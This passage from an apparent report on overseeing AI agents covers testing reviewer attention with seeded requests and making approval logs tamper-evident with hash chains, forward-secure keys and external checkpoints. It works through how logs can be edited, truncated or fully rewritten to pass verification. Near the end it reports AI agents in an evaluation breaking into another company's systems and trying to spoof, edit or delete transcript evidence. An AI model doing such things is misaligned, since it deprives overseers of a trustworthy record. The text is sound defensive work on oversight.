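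Referring doubtful cases to a person does not necessarily solve these problems. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them even though the prompts did not recommend approval. A person who returns after an agent has worked unattended for hours may also lack the context to decide. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to argue that users can intervene meaningfully only if they know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before small divergences become serious.

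For some actions, Anthropic therefore makes approval deliberately inconvenient. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button.

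## Testing whether reviewers are still paying attention

Extra steps like these help only if reviewers read the requests that reach them. An approval log doesn't record which requests should have been refused, so a firm has to check whether reviewers are reading by planting requests whose right answer it already knows.

### Skill and willingness to refuse

A fair test measures both the hit rate and the false refusal rate. The hit rate is the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses, or 100% minus the unsafe approval rate. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The hit rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who refuses everything would score 100%.

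Signal detection theory turns these rates into measures of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies them to language models acting as overseers, describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and c as where the overseer draws the line between them. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

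The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell bad requests from harmless ones. A higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before refusing.

Suppose three reviewers decide on the same 100 requests, of which 20 are bad:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | d′ | c |
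| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 8 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Cleo | 19 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 65% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

Ana and Ben approve equally often, but Ana catches twice as many bad requests and stops a third as many harmless ones. Cleo has the same d′ as Ana, so she is equally good at telling bad requests from harmless ones, but she refuses on weaker evidence.

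Ana gives 92 right answers and Cleo 83, but Cleo approves only one bad request while Ana approves four. If a leak is much worse than a delay, the firm should prefer Cleo. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of AI assistance, such as accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, miss shifts in this threshold for approval.

We can also apply the formulas to the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues compared. When we pool the volunteers' answers, d′ is about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the ledger, while c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. People who used the ledger were better at recognising malicious requests and readier to refuse. Greater readiness alone would have raised the hit rate from 45% to about 67% and the false refusal rate from 8% to about 21%. The observed rates with the ledger were 76% and 14%.

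### Seeded test requests

A reviewer's hit rate is hard to measure during real work. The reviewer in the earlier example sees 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, so 20 harmful requests would take about 100 working days to arrive, and nobody would know which ones they were. *You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect fake IDs, points out that screeners find out when they have wrongly rejected a genuine document but may never learn that they accepted a fake.

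A seeded test request is a known bad request, never executed, that the firm places among the real ones. For the accounts agent, a test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team writes a request to email `report.csv` to the auditor. The file contains invented payment rows, and the user's restriction is "summary totals only".
2. Software adds the request to the queue at a random time, on the same screen as any other.
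3. The reviewer approves or refuses it.
4. The harness records the answer and discards the request either way.
5. The screen shows that this was a test and, after a wrong answer, highlights the line that gave it away.
6. After enough tests, the firm calculates a hit rate for each type of bad request.

These tests don't measure false refusals, but the refusal rate on real requests does. Harmful requests are so rare that nearly every refusal stops a harmless one, so a reviewer who refuses 120 of 4,000 real requests in a month has a false refusal rate of about 3%. If harmful requests were common, someone would have to check a sample of the refusals to see how many were mistaken.

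Suppose the firm plants one test on each of 20 working days and the reviewer catches 14. The hit rate is 70%, but 20 tests are too few to establish it precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of long-run hit rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

with p = 0.7, n = 20 and k = 1.96. This gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. With a false refusal rate of 3%, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.9.

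If the same reviewer caught only 11 of 20 the next month, the interval would be 34% to 74%, and the firm could not conclude that the reviewer's attention had slipped. The firm would need far more tests to get a useful estimate. If a reviewer caught 140 of 200, the interval would be 63% to 76%.

This makes a monthly pass mark unfair. A reviewer who catches 85% of such requests in the long run would still score below 16 out of 20 in about one month in six. The firm would do better to pool several months of results before judging anyone.

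A perfect score causes a different problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of tests. A score of 20 out of 20 then counts as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

Reviewers may also score low because the screen leaves out information they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a relevant cue is accessible to the person overseeing a system from whether that person can detect it. If nobody on the team can find the problem even with unlimited time, the firm should fix the screen before it retrains the reviewer.

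### What airports have learned

Airports already run tests like these. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the machine displays a message that it was a test. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass an image test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

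At the European airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught an average of 88% of the projected items. This may overstate how well they would detect a real weapon, because some of the images look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In interviews, screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Problems affected 65% of the images with items projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of the images with items projected onto bags. The researchers worry that screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons.

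Secrecy also matters. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a separate programme in which role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had struggled to find role players the screeners would not recognise.

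A firm should therefore tell reviewers that it runs tests, why it runs them and how it uses the scores, but not when a test will come or what it will contain. It should also make sure the tests are running. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA attributed missing data partly to new machines whose projection software had been turned off for long periods.

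Tests may also make people more attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted image projection than at those that had not. In the paper's own four experiments, students searched for rare letters, such as a T among many Ls, with and without extra trials that always contained a target. In two of the experiments, the extra trials raised the hit rate on ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no measurable change in false alarms. In three of the four, people took about 5% to 8% longer to decide that no target was present.

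The benefit was narrow, though. When all the extra trials contained one letter, people became no better at finding the other. If this also applies to approvals, testing reviewers only with destructive shell commands would not make them better at noticing a leak in `report.csv`.

The extra trials were also frequent, making up a sixth to a quarter of the total. For tests to make up even a sixth, a reviewer with 200 real requests a day would need 40 of them, which would take about 13 minutes to read. One test a day can measure a reviewer over several months but may be too rare to improve attention. Feedback was not essential to the gain, although Becker and colleagues still recommend it.

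### Keeping tests realistic and harmless

A test that imitates a cumulative violation needs a believable history, because a careful reviewer will follow the links to earlier events. The firm could copy an old session, change the step that built the attachment, and submit the resulting request. This suits a team that reviews requests from many agents, but a developer supervising one agent would probably notice a request unrelated to the current task.

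Approving a test action should have no effect. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers changed only the displayed text. That was safe in a study but would be a bad feature in a live system, because a harness that can display one action and run another has the same weakness that the thieves exploited at Bybit.

A safer design gives the test its own record and hash, like any other request. A field hidden from the reviewer marks the record as a test, and the software that executes actions rejects every record with that mark. The audit log can then identify the approved "leak" as a test. Because the hash covers the mark, nobody can later excuse a real mistake by relabelling it as a test. The attachment should contain invented data so that, if the safeguard fails, the auditor receives a confusing email but no real payment data.

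### Feeling careful and being careful

Hit rates measure how often reviewers fail, but not where their checking goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch took physiological measurements. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed visibly in two. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

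The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had usable outcomes:

| Oversight | How they measured it | Result for silent defects |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Perceived | Participants' ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness | In 34 of 43 misses (79%), confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioral | Visible checks, such as reading code or running tests | 65 of 71 tasks (92%) included a check beyond the required one |
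| Effective | Whether participants fixed the defect | 28 of 71 defects (39%) |

Most people checked something, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 of the 71 tasks. In 35 of those, the check produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two further defects in other ways. In the billing task, people could have checked that a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance of zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed anything.

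A log entry showing that a reviewer opened `report.csv` would be evidence only of behavioral oversight. The reviewer may have checked that the columns added up without asking whether the file should contain individual payments.

Sensors were a poor substitute for test results. Across all participants, eye movements differed between caught and missed defects, but these differences disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the outcomes either. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, because the same person tended to rate themselves higher on the task where they caught the defect.

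Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that feedback may help.

The tasks were short and artificial, and their difficulty varied widely. Participants fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. Seeded requests could vary as much, so a firm should compare reviewers only on the same mix of tests.

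### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see any advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think, such as delaying the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But users rated the most effective designs lowest (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024).

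For the accounts agent, the screen could show the question "Does this file contain only totals?" before it shows the agent's explanation or an automated reviewer's verdict. If each answer took five seconds, reviewers would spend about 17 minutes a day answering for all 200 requests, or less than two minutes for only the 20 riskiest.

The evidence for a second reviewer is mixed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The simulation used recorded answers from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

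The procedure improved average accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the wrong answer in only 47% of cases. By comparison, people who saw the AI's advice after forming their own correct judgment kept that judgment in 80% of cases. An approval gate exists for the rare occasions when the agent is wrong, so a tie-breaker could make it less safe even while improving average accuracy.

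A better rule would let either reviewer stop the action. If both reviewers performed like the volunteers with the conventional prompt and their mistakes were independent, the hit rate would rise from 45% to 70%, but false refusals would rise from 8% to 16% and reading time would double. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers missed the same difficult requests. Becker and colleagues note that having two people search for rare targets helped in one study but not in another.

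Warnings that change their colour or layout are meant to counter habituation. The changes add no information, so they can help only if the screen already shows what the reviewer needs. In the coding study, a visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If the effect of a changing warning wears off as quickly, designers would have to keep changing it, and reviewers would lose time looking for familiar information in new places.

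Typed confirmations slow the reviewer down, but in research that Becker and colleagues cite, a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Typing "SEND" could become as automatic as clicking a button. Typing the number of rows in the attachment would at least require the reviewer to look at it, and the answer "4,000" might make them wonder why a summary is so long. This would take several seconds per request, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

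Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The drop in refusals that Anthropic found in long sessions is the best argument for limiting how many requests one person handles. But even if fatigue caused the entire drop, rotation could only restore the early refusal rate of about 17%. A daily limit of 50 requests per reviewer would also mean four reviewers for 200 requests, and a replacement may not know what the agent did earlier. Requests above the limit would have to wait, because approving them automatically would bypass human review.

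A firm can test any of these remedies on its own staff by giving half the reviewers the new design and using seeded requests to compare both error rates. This takes time because the firm would need roughly 170 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 45% to 60%.

### Targets for review time and approval rate

Review time is an imperfect measure of attention, though the harness can record it for every request. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect. A long review may also include time when the reviewer was away.

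A measure of reviewers' attention becomes less reliable when the firm sets a target for it. If the firm requires at least 20 seconds per request, a reviewer can open the request, look at their phone and click approve when the time is up. If the firm expects reviewers to refuse 5% of requests, reviewers can refuse enough routine ones to reach that figure and let the agents resubmit them. These refusals would make reviewers look diligent without stopping anything harmful. A target for a high approval rate, which a firm might set to keep its agents busy, would encourage reviewers to let doubtful requests through.

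Reviewers can also game seeded tests by refusing everything unusual, which shows up in the false refusal rate. They can also learn what the tests look like or warn each other, but frequent new tests make both harder.

Review time and approval rate are still useful for deciding whom to test. If a reviewer's typical time per request falls from 20 seconds to 3, they may have become careless or be getting easier requests. A few extra seeded requests would help the firm find out which.

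## How a hash chain exposes altered and missing records

Hit rates and review times come from the approval log, so anyone who can edit the log can make them look better. The log is also the main evidence after a leak. If the accounts agent emails details of four thousand payments to the auditor, the reviewer who approved the email, the developer who designed the approval screen and the administrator who runs the log may each have a motive to change the record.

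A hash chain exposes altered or missing records because each record's hash covers the previous record's hash. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Products for monitoring agents rarely use it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, who was presenting a rival system, read the official documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that could reveal tampering cryptographically.

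### Building the chain

The software computes the hash of record number i as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, recordᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, h₀. The log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this value. Without a fixed value, someone could delete the first few records and present a later one as the beginning.

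The three inputs also need a fixed encoding. If the software joined them as text, record 1 with the text "2 payments" and record 12 with the text " payments" would both become "12 payments" and could get the same hash. Stating the length of each field prevents this. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a system that authorises robots' actions, also puts a fixed label in front of the data so that nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose, such as an approval, as a hash made for another.

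One working example is Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway, which runs on a separate machine from the agent and logs every decision about a tool call. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The gateway computes the row's own hash with SHA-256 from the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's main fields.

A small chain is easy to compute by hand. We can reduce each record to a code word and take its pencil-and-paper fingerprint, as before. The toy hash is then the last two digits of

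3 × previous hash + sequence number + fingerprint

With a starting value of 00, the first record, ASK, gets 3 × 0 + 1 + 72 = 73. The second, SHOWN, gets 3 × 73 + 2 + 42 = 263, which leaves 63. The whole log for `report.csv` looks like this:

| No. | Event | Record | Fingerprint | Previous hash | Own hash |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | The agent proposes the email | ASK | 72 | 00 | 73 |
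| 2 | The harness displays the request | SHOWN | 42 | 73 | 63 |
| 3 | The reviewer approves | ALLOW | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| 4 | The harness sends the email | SEND | 87 | 28 | 75 |
| 5 | The mail server accepts it | DONE | 96 | 75 | 26 |

The last hash, 26, is the chain head. Real records would contain much more than a code word. Those described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) include the prompt the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity and the exact command that ran.

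### Running the verifier

A verifier reads the rows in order and makes three checks on each:

- **Sequence number.** It must be one higher than the number in the row before.
- **Link.** The stored previous hash must equal the own hash stored in the row before, or the starting value if this is the first row.
- **Record hash.** Recomputing the hash from the row's contents must give the stored own hash.

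Kodathala's verifier distinguishes the same three faults and reports the first one it finds.

Suppose the reviewer changes row 3 from ALLOW to DENY, which has a fingerprint of 56. Rows 1 and 2 still pass. In row 3, the sequence number and the link are still correct, but the record hash calculation is now 3 × 63 + 3 + 56 = 248, which reduces to 48, and the row stores 28. The reviewer could replace the 28 with 48, but row 4 would still store 28 as the previous hash, so its link would fail. Correcting that link would make row 4's own hash wrong, and correcting that hash would break the link in the next row.

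Now suppose the developer deletes row 2 to hide that the screen showed only a file name. The verifier goes straight from row 1 to row 3, so the sequence number jumps. The link also fails, because row 3 stores 63 as the previous hash and row 1's hash is 73. Row 3's record hash still passes, because the row itself hasn't changed. Renumbering the remaining rows would close the gap, but the link would still fail, and so would the record hashes, because they cover the sequence numbers.

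An inserted row is harder to trace. The reviewer might add a row with the word READ after row 2 to suggest that they had opened the attachment. If they number it 3, copy 63 as the previous hash and compute the correct own hash (3 × 63 + 3 + 47 = 239, or 39), the forged row passes every check. The genuine approval after it fails because it is also numbered 3 and its stored previous hash is 63 instead of 39. An investigator should therefore also examine the row above the reported fault.

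Finally, the reviewer could swap rows 3 and 4 to make it look as if the harness had sent the email before anyone approved it. All the record hashes pass, but the verifier reads the rows in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The last three rows each have the wrong sequence number and the wrong predecessor.

The table shows the result of each change if the person makes no further corrections. The last two rows are changes that the verifier cannot detect:

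| Change | Record hash | Link | Sequence number |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Editing row 3 to DENY | Fails at row 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Deleting row 2 | Passes | Fails at row 3 | Fails at row 3 |
| Inserting READ after row 2 | Passes | Fails at the genuine row 3 | Fails at the genuine row 3 |
| Swapping rows 3 and 4 | Passes | Fails at rows 4, 3 and 5 | Fails at rows 4, 3 and 5 |
| Cutting off rows 4 and 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
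| Editing row 3 and recomputing every hash from there on | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a similar verifier on 500 random edits, 500 deletions, 500 insertions and 500 reorderings, and it detected all 2,000. Nakrani points out that this result follows from the construction, so the test mainly shows that the code works. The verifier was also fast, checking 100,000 records in 1.21 seconds on a single processor core.

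### Changes that pass every check

Removing the newest records, such as rows 4 and 5, is called truncation. The three remaining rows still pass because no hash depends on later rows. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on a system for screening genome-editing plans, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a shorter log with nothing removed. For `report.csv`, the truncated log would show that the reviewer approved an email, but not that the harness sent it.

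Detecting truncation requires knowing from outside the log how long it was. A saved copy of the chain head, 26, or of the record count is enough. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a broker that carries out operations for coding agents returns each record's hash and signature to the requester as a receipt. If the log later ends at row 3, the receipt for row 5 proves that records are missing.

A complete rewrite is more work for the forger, but not much more. Suppose the log's administrator changes row 3 to DENY and recomputes everything after it:

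- Row 3: 3 × 63 + 3 + 56 = 248, so the hash is 48.
- Row 4: 3 × 48 + 4 + 87 = 235, so the hash is 35.
- Row 5: 3 × 35 + 5 + 96 = 206, so the hash is 06.

Every check passes, and the log now makes it look as if the harness sent the email against the reviewer's decision. Only the chain head differs, at 06 instead of 26, and nobody can notice the change without a copy of the old head. A long log offers little protection, because a forger could rehash 100,000 records in a few seconds at the speeds Nakrani measured.

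The administrator could also keep both versions and show one to the auditor and the other to an insurer. Both versions would pass verification, so the auditor and the insurer would discover the deception only by comparing their copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this equivocation.

Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full control of the gateway's database could rewrite the log this way. The gateway therefore has a function that returns the current chain head so that its operator can store a copy elsewhere. An outside copy does not expose a record that was false when it was written. In *Hearsay* (2026), a coding agent's harness wrote false records in 28 runs, and the hash chain passed verification in all of them.

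### Keys that change after every record

A secret key makes the log harder to rewrite. The software replaces the plain hash with a message authentication code (MAC), which only someone with the key can compute. An administrator who can write to the log's storage but does not have the key can no longer recompute the chain. BioFirewall supports using a MAC in this way.

But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite the whole log. Digital signatures have the same weakness if the intruder obtains the signing key, but they let outsiders check the records without being able to forge them.

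*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect records written before a break-in. The logging machine replaces its key after every record and erases the old one. A separate, trusted machine stores the first key and can compute all the others from it. Cryptographers call such a log forward-secure.

Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps for adding a record. With its numbering changed to start from 1, they are:

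Kᵢ = H("Encryption Key", Wᵢ, Aᵢ)

Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁, E(Kᵢ, Dᵢ), Wᵢ)

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aᵢ)

- Aᵢ is the secret authentication key for record i.
- Dᵢ is the record's content, and Wᵢ is its type, such as "approval".
- Kᵢ is the key that encrypts the content, and E(Kᵢ, Dᵢ) is the encrypted result.
- Yᵢ is the hash chain, which starts from a block of zeros.
- Zᵢ is the tag that authenticates the chain up to record i.

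The machine then destroys Aᵢ and Kᵢ. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, Aᵢ₊₁ does not reveal Aᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after record 3 and finds the key A₄. To change ALLOW to DENY in record 3, the intruder needs a new tag Z₃, which requires A₃, a key the machine has already erased. The intruder also cannot read record 3, because K₃ is gone. However, the intruder can write anything in record 4 and every record after it.

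A verifier has to check every tag to benefit from this. The conference version of *A new approach to secure logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2009) describes an attack on the scheme that works when a person checks a log still on the compromised machine and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the latest tag. The intruder can edit record 3, recompute the chain and make valid tags for records 4 and 5 with A₄. The latest tag, Z₅, then passes, and the fault at Z₃ stays hidden until the trusted machine receives the records and checks every tag.

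The scheme depends on several assumptions:

- **The trusted machine receives the first key before any intruder arrives.** It then also knows that a log should exist, so nobody can delete the whole file and claim that logging never started.
- **The logging machine really erases old keys.** A backup or a snapshot of its memory could preserve them.
- **The log eventually reaches the trusted machine.** Until then, nobody may notice a change.

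The first two assumptions are reasonable if the threat is an outsider who breaks in later, but not if the log's operator is dishonest from the start, because the operator could copy the first key.

Schneier and Kelsey also explain that the scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each record there immediately. Many agents already need a connection to reach their language model. Forward-secure keys are therefore most useful for machines that work offline, or for protecting records still waiting to be sent.

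### Truncating a forward-secure log

Forward-secure keys do not prevent truncation. If an intruder arrives after record 5 and deletes records 4 and 5, records 1 to 3 still have their original, valid tags. An intruder has good reason to do this because the newest records are the most likely to show the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice missing records the next time it contacted the logging machine. Ma and Tsudik object that the trusted machine cannot notice them unless it knows how many records there should be. Writing records at a fixed rate would solve this, but most systems log events as they happen, at irregular intervals. For example, an accounts agent might write fifty records in a minute and then none for days.

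Their remedy is to keep a single tag for the entire log instead of one per record:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁, MAC(Aᵢ, Lᵢ))

The tag μᵢ covers records L₁ to Lᵢ. After each record, the machine replaces the tag and the key with new ones and erases the record's own MAC. After record 5, the only tag and key it holds are μ₅ and A₆. To present the first three records as the whole log, an intruder would need μ₃, but the machine has overwritten that tag, and recomputing it would require the erased keys A₁ to A₃.

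The log opens with a fixed START record and ends with a closing record, after which the machine erases its last key. An investigator can therefore tell a log that ended normally from one that an intruder stopped.

Anyone who can check a MAC has the key and could use it to forge records. Ma and Tsudik therefore have the logging machine keep a second tag, made with different keys, that only a trusted machine can check. An auditor with the first set of keys could still deceive another auditor, but not the trusted machine. They also describe a version that uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the logging machine can produce. The fastest variant they tested took about 5.6 milliseconds per record on a laptop of the time.

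With a single tag, the check can detect that one record in a million has changed, but it can't show which one. Keeping the separate MACs would identify the changed record, but it would also let an intruder combine the first three into a valid μ₃, because the method of combining them is public. Ma and Tsudik extended their scheme to prevent this attack.

Old backups are another weakness. A backup from when the log had three records includes μ₃, so an intruder who finds it can restore it to produce a shorter log that passes verification. Comparing the restored log with a copy of the latest tag or record count held by someone else would expose this.

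Syslog-ng, a program that collects logs on Linux and similar systems, includes a version of this design. According to the manual for its *secure-logging* module, each record gets a sequence number and its own encryption key, which the program discards after use. A separate file holds a MAC for the entire log. The administrator has to store the first key somewhere else, because the program deletes it from the machine after the first record.

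### False alarms

A failed check proves that the log differs from what the verifier expected, but not that anyone tampered with it, because ordinary software faults can also make a check fail.

Inconsistent encoding is one cause, as it is with approval hashes. A program might write an amount as 200.0 and later read it back as 200, or store the letter é as one character in one place and as an e plus an accent in another. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format that permits only one way to write each value. Another solution is to store the exact bytes that were hashed.

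An encoding fault often makes the record hash fail in every row that contains an affected value, perhaps hundreds of them, while the links and sequence numbers pass. A forger who changed one approval would usually leave a single failure. This pattern therefore suggests an encoding fault but does not prove it, since a forger could also edit hundreds of rows.

Two parts of a harness can also break the chain by writing at the same moment. Suppose one logs the mail server's reply while another logs a new proposal. Both read 75 as the latest hash, and both write a row numbered 5. Whichever row comes second in the file then has a repeated number and a previous hash that doesn't match the row before it, as if someone had inserted a row. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, prevents this by putting all writes in a queue.

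A queue records events in the order they reached the log, which may differ from the order they happened. If two tools run in parallel, the one that finishes first is logged first, even if it started later. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the harness mark such events as concurrent, so an investigator does not conclude that one caused the other.

A clock correction can make records appear out of order. If the computer sets its clock back two minutes between the approval and the email, the log may show an approval at 14:03 and an email at 14:02. The chain still verifies, but software that requires times to increase will report an error. An investigator should rely on the sequence numbers for the order of records and treat the times as approximate.

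*Hearsay* leaves the time out of the hash. Converting the times to another time zone would then cause no false alarm, but someone could also change the time of an approval without breaking the chain, which could matter if the approval had an expiry time. Including the time in the hash and always writing it in the same format is safer.

Routine maintenance can break a chain too. Many systems save space through log rotation, which overwrites the oldest files. The syslog-ng manual warns that this destroys the chain. Its alternative is to stop logging, copy the log, current key and MAC file to another machine, and delete only the log before restarting. The verifier can then check each part of the log using the key and MAC from the part before it.

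### Erasing personal data

The log for `report.csv` may contain names and payments that the firm has to delete after some time, or when a person named in it asks. Deleting the record or replacing the names with blanks would break the chain.

The solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The software encrypts the data and stores it separately, and the record contains only the data's hash, or digest. When the firm erases the data, the digest remains, so every hash in the chain can still be recomputed. In the earlier example, a file containing only the supplier name BOLT had the fingerprint 48. The chained record would contain 48, and it could still be verified even if the file were erased.

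In Kodathala's gateway, a cleaning process clears the encrypted data from rows older than the retention period and marks those rows as redacted. It never deletes a row, and it adds a record of the redaction to the chain. An investigator can still see that the gateway allowed an email and when, but not what the email contained.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the encryption key, but the paper's process clears the encrypted data instead. A backup made before the data was cleared would still contain it, and the gateway's master key could decrypt it. If each person's data had its own random key, destroying that key would make every copy unreadable, including backups, unless the key had been backed up too.

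Erasing a record by destroying its key works only if the keys are independent of each other. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each record's key derives from one master secret. This lets an operator show an auditor three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest, but it is unsuitable for erasure because anyone with the master secret can derive a destroyed key again.

A digest can also reveal the data it replaced. Someone who suspects that the erased supplier was BOLT can compute the fingerprint, get 48 and find the same number in the log. With SHA-256, a match would be almost certain proof, and a computer could try every supplier in the country within seconds. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and encrypt that value along with the data. Destroying the key then makes both unreadable, so guessing no longer works.

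This protection also makes an investigation harder. Even if the auditor still has a copy of `report.csv`, an investigator without the random value can't check it against the digest to show that it is the file the agent sent. The firm therefore has to consider how long it might take to discover a leak. If it destroys the key after 30 days and learns of the leak after 60, the log will still show that a reviewer approved an email to the auditor, but not whether the attachment contained totals or four thousand payments.

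## Checkpoints held by outsiders and Merkle tree proofs

Exposing a rewritten or truncated hash chain requires an old copy of the chain head that the log's operator cannot change. A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and chain head at one moment. Anchoring means placing checkpoints with a party or in a medium outside the operator's control.

Suppose the accounts firm sends its insurer a signed checkpoint that reads "5 records, chain head 26" just after the mail server accepts the email. A month later the log has 900 records, and the insurer asks for a copy and recomputes the chain as far as record 5. If nobody has changed those records, the hash there is still 26. If the administrator has rewritten the approval as a refusal, the hash is 06, and if the administrator has cut the log back to three records, there is no record 5. The firm cannot claim that the insurer invented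 the number, because the firm signed it.

The log's administrator could forge it, but so could the AI agents whose actions it records. In 2026, AI agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, notes that the outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. He concludes that the evidence should not depend only on records the agents can reach.

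### How often to anchor

A checkpoint protects only the records written before it. If the agents at a larger firm write 10 records a second and the firm anchors every five minutes, 10 × 300 = 3,000 records are unprotected just before the next checkpoint. Any delay in the anchor itself adds to this:

unprotected records ≤ records per second × (interval + anchoring delay)

With a one-minute delay, the maximum is 3,600. An intruder who knows the schedule and breaks in just after a checkpoint has nearly five minutes to write a different history.

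Some systems anchor after a fixed number of records instead. This suits a busy log, but an accounts agent that writes fifty records and then none for days would not reach a threshold of 100 in that time, leaving the newest records unprotected. Anchoring at whichever limit comes first, time or record count, is safer.

Brömme suggests anchoring routine messages in periodic batches and high-impact events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately. For `report.csv`, the harness could anchor the approval and wait for confirmation before it sends the email. An intruder who then took over the machine could not change the approval to a refusal without being detected. The record that the email was sent would need its own checkpoint.

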